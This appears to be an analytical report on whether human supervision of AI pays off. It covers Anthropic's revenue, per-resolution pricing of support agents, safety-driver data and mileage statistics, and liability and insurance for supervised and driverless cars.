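Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's filing valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. A run rate of $81 billion is 0.2% of that. An earlier estimate of the market, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), counted all the labour that AI could in theory replace. According to the companies, AI can increasingly do whole tasks by itself, whereas ordinary business software mostly makes workers more productive. For the near term, the filing describes a more modest opportunity, which is to make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive".

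The 0.2% doesn't prove that supervision is what keeps revenue down. Revenue depends on how much of the world's work people give to AI, how much labour they save on it, and how much of the saving the seller can charge for:

revenue = value of all the work × share given to AI × share of labour saved × seller's share of the saving.

The software company that He and colleagues studied gives a rough idea of the last factor. It spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code and got 1.46 times the output. If a developer costs $15,000 a month and the extra pull requests were worth as much as the old ones, the additional output was worth $6,900 a month, and Anthropic received about 12% of that.

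Suppose sellers receive 12% of what customers save, and customers save 57% of the labour, as GDPval's formula implies for GPT-5.5 with full review. Customers would then have to use AI for about 3% of the world's knowledge work to generate $81 billion in revenue. Without any review, they would save 99% of the labour, and the same revenue would require only 1.7%. Both shares are plausible, so we can't tell from revenue alone how much value supervision uses up.

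Under the formula, the amount of work people give to AI accounts for most of the potential growth in revenue, whether or not people review its output. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's scenarios in which AI remains a helpful sidekick and matters about as much as the internet, and another in which it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly autonomously. If companies used AI for half of the $40 trillion without review, sellers would earn about $2.4 trillion a year at a 12% share. With full review, they would earn about $1.4 trillion.

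But the two are connected, because some tasks are worth less than the cost of checking them, and the $40 trillion excludes any of these tasks that nobody does today. So review could be holding back a large market even though it appears to cost each existing customer less than half of the saving.

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, of which $70.7 billion falls in the year after September 2026. The rest averages about $117 billion a year, well above its present revenue. Anthropic could cover that by doubling the supervised work it sells, from about 3% of knowledge work to 6% in the example above, so it needs to grow but doesn't yet need to remove the human reviewer.

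### What would show that supervised AI captures most of the value

The most useful evidence would come from comparing customers who stop checking AI output with similar customers who check everything. If those who stopped checking bought no more AI, review wouldn't be holding back demand, and a supervised product would capture most of the available value. If they bought many times as much, the supervised product would be capturing little of that value, even though it earns billions. AI companies' revenue figures don't separate the two groups.

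Another sign would be customers who paid nearly as much for supervised AI as for the people supervising it. The company in He's study is far from this, since $856 is about 6% of $15,000. Anthropic comes closest. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that the value of Anthropic's own Claude usage, at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. The usage then kept growing, and Anthropic's engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work.

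At face value, this means a company can use more than a dollar of supervised AI for every dollar it spends on staff. But Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices, and the comparison leaves out stock-based pay, which may be a large part of what its employees earn. The usage also includes running experiments and producing training data for new models, and few other companies could use so much AI that way.

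A report by the Anthropic Institute gives some idea of what the company's employees gain from directing AI agents. By August, the agents were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Output per person rose much less between December 2025 and May 2026, and the increase was uneven.

| Measure | Output per employee compared with before |
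|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1x |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1x |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7x |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4x |
| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4x |

Sales and hiring probably gained less because a customer or candidate has to agree, which takes time that an agent can't save. Commits gained most, rising fivefold, but this probably overstates the value of the engineers' extra code, since Demirer and colleagues found that such gains shrink before release. Contracts and hires, which increased less, are closer to finished work, although Anthropic was also growing fast, which may have kept its staff busier than usual.

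Customers outside software, cybersecurity and the life sciences may be doing worse. Cabot Wealth found the examples from those three fields in Anthropic's filing impressive, but thought the results from other parts of the economy were "anything but". Anthropic chose these examples to show investors, so the average customer in those other fields has presumably gained less. But the number of customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to more than 11,900 by the end of September, according to The Standard. Many companies evidently think AI is worth the price even with the cost of checking it.

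### Paying only when no person helps

Anthropic earns most of its money whether or not the customer can use the result. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that $3.8 billion of the company's 2025 revenue, or 83%, came from usage charges, and most of the rest from subscriptions. A customer who is charged for usage and rejects a draft pays again for the next one, so the AI's failures can increase the seller's revenue. GPT-5 averaged 2.6 attempts per acceptable document in GDPval, and at that rate a customer who kept trying would pay 2.6 times as much as one who got a good result on the first attempt.

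Some companies that sell AI customer-service agents bear the risk that the agent will fail to resolve a case. Intercom launched its agent, Fin, in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved case and charged nothing for cases Fin passed to an employee. Sierra also charges for outcomes and generally waives the fee when a person has to take over. Salesforce started in 2024 with a list price of $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent resolved it, and added a charge per action the following year.

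Under these contracts, customers pay for work done without a person. Suppose a support employee costs $30 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each case, so each case costs $6. The company receives 100 cases, and an agent tries all of them and resolves 60. The table shows what the buyer gains at the launch prices above.

| Arrangement | Staff | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees handle every case | $600 | $0 | $600 |
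| Agent resolves 60, at 99 cents per resolution | $240 | $59 | $299 |
| Agent resolves 60, at $2 per conversation | $240 | $200 | $440 |
| Agent resolves 60, at 99 cents per resolution, and an employee checks all 100 replies | $390 | $59 | $449 |
| Agent resolves 90, at 99 cents per resolution | $60 | $89 | $149 |

The buyer saves half of its costs even though *h* is still 0.4, because the agent costs very little and some cases no longer need an employee at all. If an employee spent three minutes checking each reply before it went out, the check would cost $1.50 a case, more than the agent does, and the saving would fall from $301 to $151.

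Removing the person also raises the seller's revenue if the customer pays per resolution. When the agent improves from 60 resolutions to 90, a seller paid per resolution earns 50% more from the same customer, while one paid per conversation still earns $200. Pricing per resolution therefore gives the seller a direct financial reason to keep cases away from employees.

Intercom also has a reason to count generously. It treats a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, but also if they leave without asking for more help. Some of those customers will have given up. If 10 of the 60 phone the company the next day, the company will have paid $9.90 for resolutions that didn't happen and will pay employees another $60 to deal with the calls, so its saving falls from $301 to $241. Others will buy from someone else next time without calling, so the company has to read a sample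 of the conversations to find out what the agent told them. Reading one case in 50 would take far less time than checking every reply, and a company can work this way because a wrong answer about a parcel usually does little harm.

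## Do the data gathered under supervision pay for the supervised phase?

A taxi company with a safety driver in every car loses money on each trip, but the data it collects may be worth more than the loss. Whenever the safety driver steps in, the company gets a training example that shows the software what to do instead. The cars also record rare situations, and their total mileage provides statistical evidence on whether they can operate without a safety driver.

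### Corrections as training data

When a safety driver takes over, the company can record what the sensors detected, what the software planned and what the driver did. Engineers then train the software to take the same action in similar situations. Ordinary human driving rarely provides such examples, because a good driver seldom ends up in the positions the software gets into.

Users of an AI agent provide something similar when they accept, edit or reject its suggestions. Edits are the most useful because they pair the agent's attempt with a better answer. A rejection shows only that something was wrong, and an acceptance may mean only that the user was in a hurry. Careless reviewing therefore lets errors through and also makes the training data worse.

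Corrections become more expensive as the software improves. A safety driver who earns $20 an hour in a car averaging 25 miles an hour costs 80 cents a mile. According to Fortune (2024), the best independent data at the time suggested that a Tesla could drive no more than 125 miles before its driver had to intervene. At that rate, each correction from a paid safety driver would cost $100 in wages. If the driver had to intervene only every 10,000 miles, each correction would cost $8,000.

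Much of the useful training data doesn't require supervised operation. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's models on 5.6 million miles that safety drivers had driven by hand, and excluded all the miles the software had driven. Those 447,000 hours of driving would cost about $9 million at $20 an hour. They also found that a model learned as much from ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of demonstrations. Driverless cars can also record other traffic, so a company can keep collecting this data after its safety drivers have left. But all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, and footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

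### Rare situations

Most driving is uneventful, so the software learns little from another ordinary mile. Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo Discusses Data-centric AI* describes a talk in which Dolgov said that examples of situations with little or no existing data can drastically improve performance. Waymo has invested heavily in finding such examples automatically.

A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour cover 60,000 miles a day, so they would meet a situation that occurs once every million miles about every 17 days. Tesla's customers drive about 29 million miles a day with its supervised software, according to Carscoops, and would meet the same situation about 29 times a day. Engineers can replay a recorded situation with each new version of the software, or change the weather or another driver's speed, so the recording remains useful as a test after the software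 has learned from it.

Driverless cars also encounter rare situations. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary of Waymo's methods, describes a system called the Critic, which flags poor driving on driverless trips and generates better alternatives as training data. The safety driver's contribution is to get the car through the situation without a crash, which matters a great deal while the software is weak and much less once it can handle most surprises safely.

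### How many miles show that a car is safe enough?

If a car has a probability *p* of failing on each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock would take 12.5 years. The next table adds the cost of safety drivers at 80 cents a mile.

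| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show the car is no worse | Wages | Miles to show the car is 20% better | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | $220 million | 11 billion | $9 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | $3 million | 161 million | $129 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | $1.3 million | 65 million | $52 million |

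A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It would have to be about four times as safe to have an even chance of doing so. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The 11 billion miles in the table would give a car that was 20% safer an 80% chance of proving it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates like these for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, because the rule of three doesn't use that distribution. It also matters little for the estimate of 11 billion, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have nearly 100 deaths over that distance.

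A short driverless record without failures proves little about safety. In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents, as Compton reported. By the rule of three, this supports only 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below one incident every 127,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so even if "notable" covered every reported crash, Tesla would have needed about four times the distance, still without an incident, to show that its cars crash no more often than people do.

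Supervised miles are also harder to interpret than driverless ones, because the safety driver prevents some crashes. A long run without a death shows only that the car and the person are safe together. Kalra and Paddock explain that developers can analyse each intervention afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed on its own. The number of failures then depends partly on how accurate that judgment is.

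### Shortening the proof

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so companies can measure injury rates much sooner. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars avoid crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags better than people do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. These results suggest that the cars also cause fewer deaths, but only if severe and minor crashes have similar causes. Software might avoid nearly every minor collision and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

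Simulation adds miles cheaply. Waymo (2023) drew on tens of millions of miles on public roads over the previous decade and tens of billions in simulation, or roughly a thousand simulated miles for every real one. But if simulated pedestrians never step out from behind a parked van, another billion simulated miles won't show what the car would do when a real pedestrian does. Simulation works best for testing known situations, and road driving is still needed to discover unknown ones.

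Waymo removed its safety drivers before it had statistical proof about deaths. Its driverless total had just passed a million miles in early 2023, too few to compare even its crash rate with that of human drivers. The total reached 170.7 million by December 2025, according to Waymo. It would have passed 275 million around the middle of 2026 at the rate the company reported in February, more than four million miles a week, though the rule of three applies only if nobody died in a crash on those miles. Waymo therefore gathered most of its direct evidence after it had stopped paying for supervision.

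That order carries a risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that putting imperfect cars on the road may help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but that public anger after a crash could stop the whole industry. The supervised phase has to produce enough evidence to make the first driverless trips a reasonable risk, which takes far less than proving that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

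### Every new version weakens the evidence

A software update may fix one fault and introduce another, so miles driven with the old version are only partial evidence of the new one's safety. If Waymo changed its software once a month, each version would cover about 17 million miles at the February rate. That is enough to compare injury rates, but even if no one died, those miles would show only that the death rate was below 17 per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate.

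The old miles keep some value if most of the software stays the same. Suppose engineers halve the weight of all earlier miles at every monthly update. The effective total would approach a limit of 35 million miles, however long the company kept driving. A company that improves its software quickly may therefore never be able to use mileage alone to prove a claim about deaths.

Replaying old situations can reveal whether an update has broken something that used to work. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) describes Waymo's review before each major advance. But Kalra and Paddock expected that confirming an improvement on the road would still take many millions of miles.

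### The same calculation for an agent

Suppose a company will stop checking an agent's work once it is 95% confident that the agent errs in fewer than 1% of tasks. It must first check 299 tasks in a row without finding an error. At GDPval's average of $86 per review, this costs about $25,700, which the company recovers by skipping review on the next 299 tasks. To be equally confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000 tasks without finding an error, at a cost of about $258,000.

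To pass reliably, an agent must be much better than the standard. One that errs in 0.5% of tasks has only a 22% chance of completing 299 without an error, while one that errs in 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the reviewer misses one error in five, the company needs about 375 tasks that appear correct to reach the same confidence.

The tasks must resemble the work the agent will do later, because 299 correct invoices are little evidence that it can handle contracts. The count starts again with each new model. A department that produces 1,000 documents a year would have to check about 30% of them each time it changed models, so a small customer might never finish before the next model arrived. The seller could combine results from many customers if they did similar work and shared their corrections.

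### When customers pay to supervise

Waymo had to pay its safety drivers, whereas Tesla's customers pay to supervise its software. Carscoops reported that they had driven more than 10.03 billion miles with it. At 80 cents a mile, paid safety drivers would have cost about $8 billion. Tesla counts 1.74 million subscriptions, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that this includes people who bought the software outright. About half pay monthly, which would bring in about $1 billion a year at the American price of $99 a month.

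Tesla therefore doesn't need the data to cover the cost of the supervisor. The data still have to cover the cost of the engineers and computers that turn them into better software, but subscription revenue can help with that. Tesla can afford a supervised phase that lasts many years, and it has less reason to end it than a company that pays drivers by the hour.

Customers' data have disadvantages, however. Customers drive where they like, and may take over merely because the car is too slow to change lanes. A company can send its safety drivers to a difficult junction at night and ask them to explain each intervention. It pays far more per mile for this driving, but can choose miles that improve the software more.

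### What did 10 billion miles buy?

Elon Musk has repeatedly linked the end of supervision to Tesla's mileage. TeslaMagz reports that he had long said broad regulatory approval would require about 6 billion miles. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he was responding to a post about competition from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which Tesla's supporters thought was far behind on real-world training. The claim therefore also served Tesla's commercial interests.

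Tesla customers drove 4.25 billion supervised miles in 2025, more than in the previous four years combined, according to figures in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). The total has since passed Musk's figure of 10 billion, but that did not bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that owners will at first get it only by adding their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet. At 29 million miles a day, Tesla will have roughly twice Musk's figure by the second quarter of 2027.

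Waymo removed its safety drivers after tens of millions of road miles, at least a hundred times fewer. It also restricted its service to chosen areas and used different equipment, so mileage isn't the only difference. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls using several kinds of sensors indispensable, whereas some competitors hope to rely on cameras alone. More training can't help much with an object the sensors don't detect. Waymo has an interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of testing and driving data.

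Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving models' prediction error fell as a power law when model size, data and computing power increased together. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the error by the same proportion, so returns diminish with scale. If doubling the data cut the error by 19%, a company with 10 million miles would need another 10 million for that gain, but one with 10 billion would need another 10 billion.

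The researchers could fit their results better by assuming that the error would never fall below some minimum. They thought this minimum might come from the limited data, overlapping examples or the simplified description of each scene, so it may not be a real limit. They also found that the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, and needed much more data. This suggests that extra data could remain valuable for longer in driving than in language.

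In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the simulator performance of a model trained to imitate drivers had nearly leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. This is weak evidence about large commercial fleets, because the rare situations that make a supervisor necessary may barely affect the simulator's scores. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles would appear about 100 times in Tesla's first 10 billion miles. Another 10 billion could double the examples of that event while barely changing average performance.

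### The supervised phase as an investment

A taxi company can recover the investment quickly once it has many passengers. In the $20-an-hour example, a safety driver costs $10 a ride and Waymo's remote agents cost 59 cents. On 400,000 rides a week, removing the safety drivers saves nearly $3.8 million a week, which would repay $220 million in safety drivers' wages in a little over a year. Waymo's actual wage bill before its first million driverless miles was probably much lower, since 30 million supervised miles would cost only $24 million at 80 cents a mile. Developing the cars and software must have cost far more than those wages.

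But nearly all of this return comes from wages the company saves after the safety drivers leave. If it has an even chance of removing them, the expected saving is halved. If the supervised phase lasts five years longer than planned, the company pays five more years of wages before it earns anything back. The data justify starting a supervised taxi service, but they are also a reason to end supervision as soon as possible, so they don't refute the argument that supervised operation itself earns little.

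The reply would be stronger if the data made a product more valuable while people still supervised it. In a taxi, better software may prevent crashes and make the ride smoother, but the remaining human share, *h*, stays at 1 until the safety driver leaves. With an agent, each improvement can save more labour. On GDPval's formula, raising the success rate from GPT-5's 39% to GPT-5.5's 84.9% cuts the expert's time from 360 minutes to 175, even though the expert still reviews everything. If users' corrections produced part of that improvement, they were worth money while the reviewer was still in place. OpenAI's published win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from those corrections.

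Tesla may be another exception, because the number of people paying for its supervised software grew by 460,000 between the end of March and the end of September 2026. That growth doesn't show how much the driving data helped, since Tesla also stopped including lane-keeping in new cars. Better evidence would be subscribers staying longer after updates trained on customers' corrections, especially where Tesla has no plans for driverless service. If enough of them did, the data would pay for themselves during the supervised phase.

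## Does keeping a person responsible save money on liability and insurance?

When a supervised car crashes, the human supervisor usually gets much of the blame, and the supervisor's insurer pays much of the damages. If the software company removes the supervisor, it may have to pay all of the damages itself. Keeping a supervisor could therefore save the company money on liability, even if it saves nothing on wages.

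The saving depends on whether the company employs the supervisor. Employers generally have to pay for accidents their staff cause at work, so a taxi company pays for a crash whether its safety driver or its software was at fault. A carmaker doesn't employ its customers, so it can leave much of the cost of a crash with them. Companies therefore save mainly on supervised systems they sell, such as Tesla's, and hardly at all on robotaxis with safety drivers.

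### Who is liable

The next table shows who usually has to pay for damage under each kind of operation. The British column describes the system that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will complete.

| Kind of operation | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Level 2) | The driver, and sometimes the carmaker too | The driver's insurer |
| Standby (Level 3) | Unsettled | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the carmaker |
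| Driverless (Level 4) | The operator or the manufacturer | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the operator or manufacturer |

The United States has no federal law on who is liable for crashes involving automated driving, so courts apply ordinary state tort law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An injured person sues the driver for negligence if the driver's mistake caused the crash, or the manufacturer if a defect in the car did. In a Level 2 car, both can contribute to the same crash, and a jury then has to divide the blame.

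At Level 3, a carmaker can promise to accept the blame while its system is driving. Mercedes did so for its Drive Pilot system. According to Driving.co.uk's *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, the promise covered faults in the technology but not a driver's failure to meet their own duty of care, and it ended when the driver took over after a 10-second warning. The lawyers Nelson and Niehaus (2022) called the promise "practically illusory" for American consumers and insurers. Such a promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. Widen (2023) argued in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* that existing law doesn't settle questions such as whether the manufacturer would be criminally liable if a Level 3 car ran a red light and killed someone without ever asking its driver to take over. Carmakers have since pulled back from Level 3, so few owners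 have even a limited promise.

A driverless car has no driver to sue. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are beginning to argue that such a car is defective whenever it behaves in a way a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect. Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to send notices of traffic violations directly to the manufacturer or operator, according to Greenberg Traurig. But removing the driver doesn't always mean buying more insurance. Michigan and Mississippi require only the same liability cover as for an ordinary car, according to *Highly automated vehicles*, a list of state laws from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

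Under British law, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. The driver of a Level 2 car has to monitor it, and so remains responsible. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who is in a position to control a self-driving car but isn't controlling it is the "user-in-charge", and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. If the car issues a demand to take over, this immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user could still commit an offence.

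A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that the car was driving itself and that no demand to take over had expired. Only the car's records are likely to show this. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies insurers' access to such data as one of the main questions the government has yet to settle.

The immunity covers only criminal law. Under an earlier Act of 2018, *Automated vehicles: liability of insurers etc*, the insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can recover the money from whoever was at fault, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2018). A company will also be responsible for how each self-driving car drives, and a car without a user-in-charge will need a licensed operator as well, according to the law firm SHMA. Much of the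 2024 Act is not yet in force. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for full implementation.

### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury trial tested how well a supervising driver protects a carmaker from liability. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV whose owners, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it, and Benavides died.

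In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the blame on McGee, the driver. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla had to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. If nobody had been driving, Tesla might have owed all of it, so McGee's share of the blame may have saved the company about $86 million. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to $243 million, nearly twice the victims' entire compensation.

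*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' side contended Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. This kind of claim arises only because a person is supervising. A company that sells supervised driving has to convince customers that the software is good enough to pay for and also that they can't trust it. If its marketing is more convincing on the first point than the second, plaintiffs can use the misled driver as evidence against the company, which had counted on that driver to take the blame.

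Tesla may not pay the full amount. It says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would cut the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the $200 million in punitive damages unchanged.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in July that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An association of property and casualty insurers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also filed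 a joint brief supporting Tesla. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict, Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

This was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB, so for years the driver's responsibility had protected the company well in court. One such verdict also adds little to the cost of each mile. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its newer supervised software, and $243 million spread over that distance is 2.4 cents a mile.

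### The human who takes the blame

McGee played the role that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if they had very little control over what happened, and so protect the system and the company that built it. One of the paper's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over without warning. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

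McGee is a poor example of this, since he could have prevented the crash by looking at the road. A safety driver's position is closer to what Elish described, because the company sets the length of shifts and decides whether the driver works alone. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

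The safety driver therefore shielded Uber from criminal charges but not from the other consequences of the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, suspended its testing for months, and gave up its self-driving business in 2020. A company that keeps a person in the car mainly to take the blame may be protecting itself from only the smallest of these losses.

Elish was criticising this arrangement, and a company that openly relied on it would have trouble defending itself. If its records showed that people can't reliably catch the system's mistakes, a plaintiff's lawyer could use those records to argue that the company knew its supervision didn't work. The company's legal protection is strongest where supervision does prevent crashes.

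### Fewer crashes mean fewer claims

Removing the driver may also reduce insurance claims. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared injury and property-damage claims against Waymo's cars with those against privately owned cars in the same areas. Their second study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

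The first study also covered miles that Waymo employees drove by hand or supervised. The next table combines its results, which Carrier Management (2023) reported, with the second study's.

| Who was driving | Miles | Fewer injury claims than private cars |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's trained drivers, by hand | 14.4 million | 45% |
| Software, with a specialist aboard | 35.2 million | 92% |
| Software, driverless (first study) | 3.9 million | 100% |
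| Software, driverless (second study) | 25.3 million | 92% |

Waymo's software had 92% fewer claims whether or not a specialist was aboard. The miles come from different years and versions of the software, so the match may be partly luck, and Waymo presumably removed the specialists first where the cars drove best. Still, the saving on claims seems to come from the software, so a company can get it while keeping a supervisor. Removing the specialists saved Waymo their wages, apparently without increasing claims.

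Some of the reduction does not come from the software. When trained drivers drove Waymo's cars themselves, they had 45% fewer injury claims than the baseline of insured private cars, because professional drivers in well-maintained cars are safer than the public. The baseline is also uncertain. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study had to estimate how far the private cars had travelled. If their owners drove less than the estimate, they made more claims per mile than the study assumed and Waymo's advantage was larger, but if they drove more, it was smaller.

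The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had no part in Waymo's work, found smaller but still large reductions. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The reduction in all reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. An insurer therefore can't assume that a good record in one city will carry over to another.

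Other operators have less evidence than Waymo to show an insurer. Waymo is the only large operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, and outsiders can't calculate an operator's claim rate without that figure. Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the second Swiss Re study.

### Discounts for miles driven by software

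Some insurers already charge drivers less for using supervised software. In January 2026, Lemonade began cutting its rate per mile by about 50% whenever a Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is engaged, according to Claims Journal (2026). Lemonade can tell from the cars' data whether the software or the owner was driving. Tesla's own insurance business had offered a discount of up to 10%, as Electrek noted.

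The difference between 50% and 10% suggests that insurers don't yet know how much safer the supervised system is. InsideEVs found it unclear what data Lemonade was relying on. Lemonade may also be charging low rates at first to win customers, and could raise them if claims are higher than expected.

Lemonade typically charges a few cents a mile before the discount, plus a fixed charge, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. If the rate is 5 cents and the owner drives 1,000 miles a month with the software engaged, the discount saves $25 a month, about a quarter of the $99 monthly subscription. The owner gets the discount while still watching the road, so it makes supervised driving more valuable and gives nobody a reason to remove the supervisor.

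### Insurance per mile and wages per mile

A driver costs far more per mile than insurance does. The safety driver paid $20 an hour in the earlier example costs 80 cents a mile, and General Motors' older estimates imply about $2. Private insurance at Lemonade's rates costs a few cents a mile. A taxi company pays more for insurance than a private owner because its cars are on busy streets all day and carry passengers who may be hurt. But its insurance would have to cost 16 times the 5 cents above to reach the safety driver's 80 cents.

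A calculation based on claims gives a similar answer. In the Swiss Re data, private cars had a little over three property-damage claims per million miles. Suppose that every million miles brings three property claims at $10,000 each and one injury claim at $100,000. Claims would then cost 13 cents a mile, or a little over 1 cent with Waymo's reductions. Better driving would therefore save the company about 12 cents a mile, compared with 80 cents from removing the safety driver.

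Deaths could change this result because a single award can be very large. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, liability would match a driver's wage of 80 cents a mile if each death cost the company about $73 million. If every death cost as much as the Benavides verdict, liability would come to $2.65 a mile, and a taxi company could lose more from lawsuits than it saved on drivers. Most fatal crashes cost those responsible far less than that. If a car had a quarter of the human death rate, liability would not match the wage until the average cost per death reached $294 million.

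Even these comparisons are too favourable to the safety driver, because a taxi company that keeps one still has to pay for its crashes. It avoids liability only for the crashes the safety driver prevents, and in Waymo's data there seem to be few of those.

Carmakers can't ignore liability the way a taxi company saving a $20 hourly wage can, because they sell their software for only a few dollars an hour. Tesla earns at most $99 a month from a subscriber to its supervised system. If it took on liability for 1,000 miles of driving a month at 5 cents a mile, it would pay $50, about half of that revenue. Tesla could charge more, since the owner would no longer need to insure those miles, and fewer crashes would also lower the cost. But carmakers still have a serious reason to keep the driver responsible, at least until the software is good enough to charge much more for.

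### When an AI agent makes the mistake

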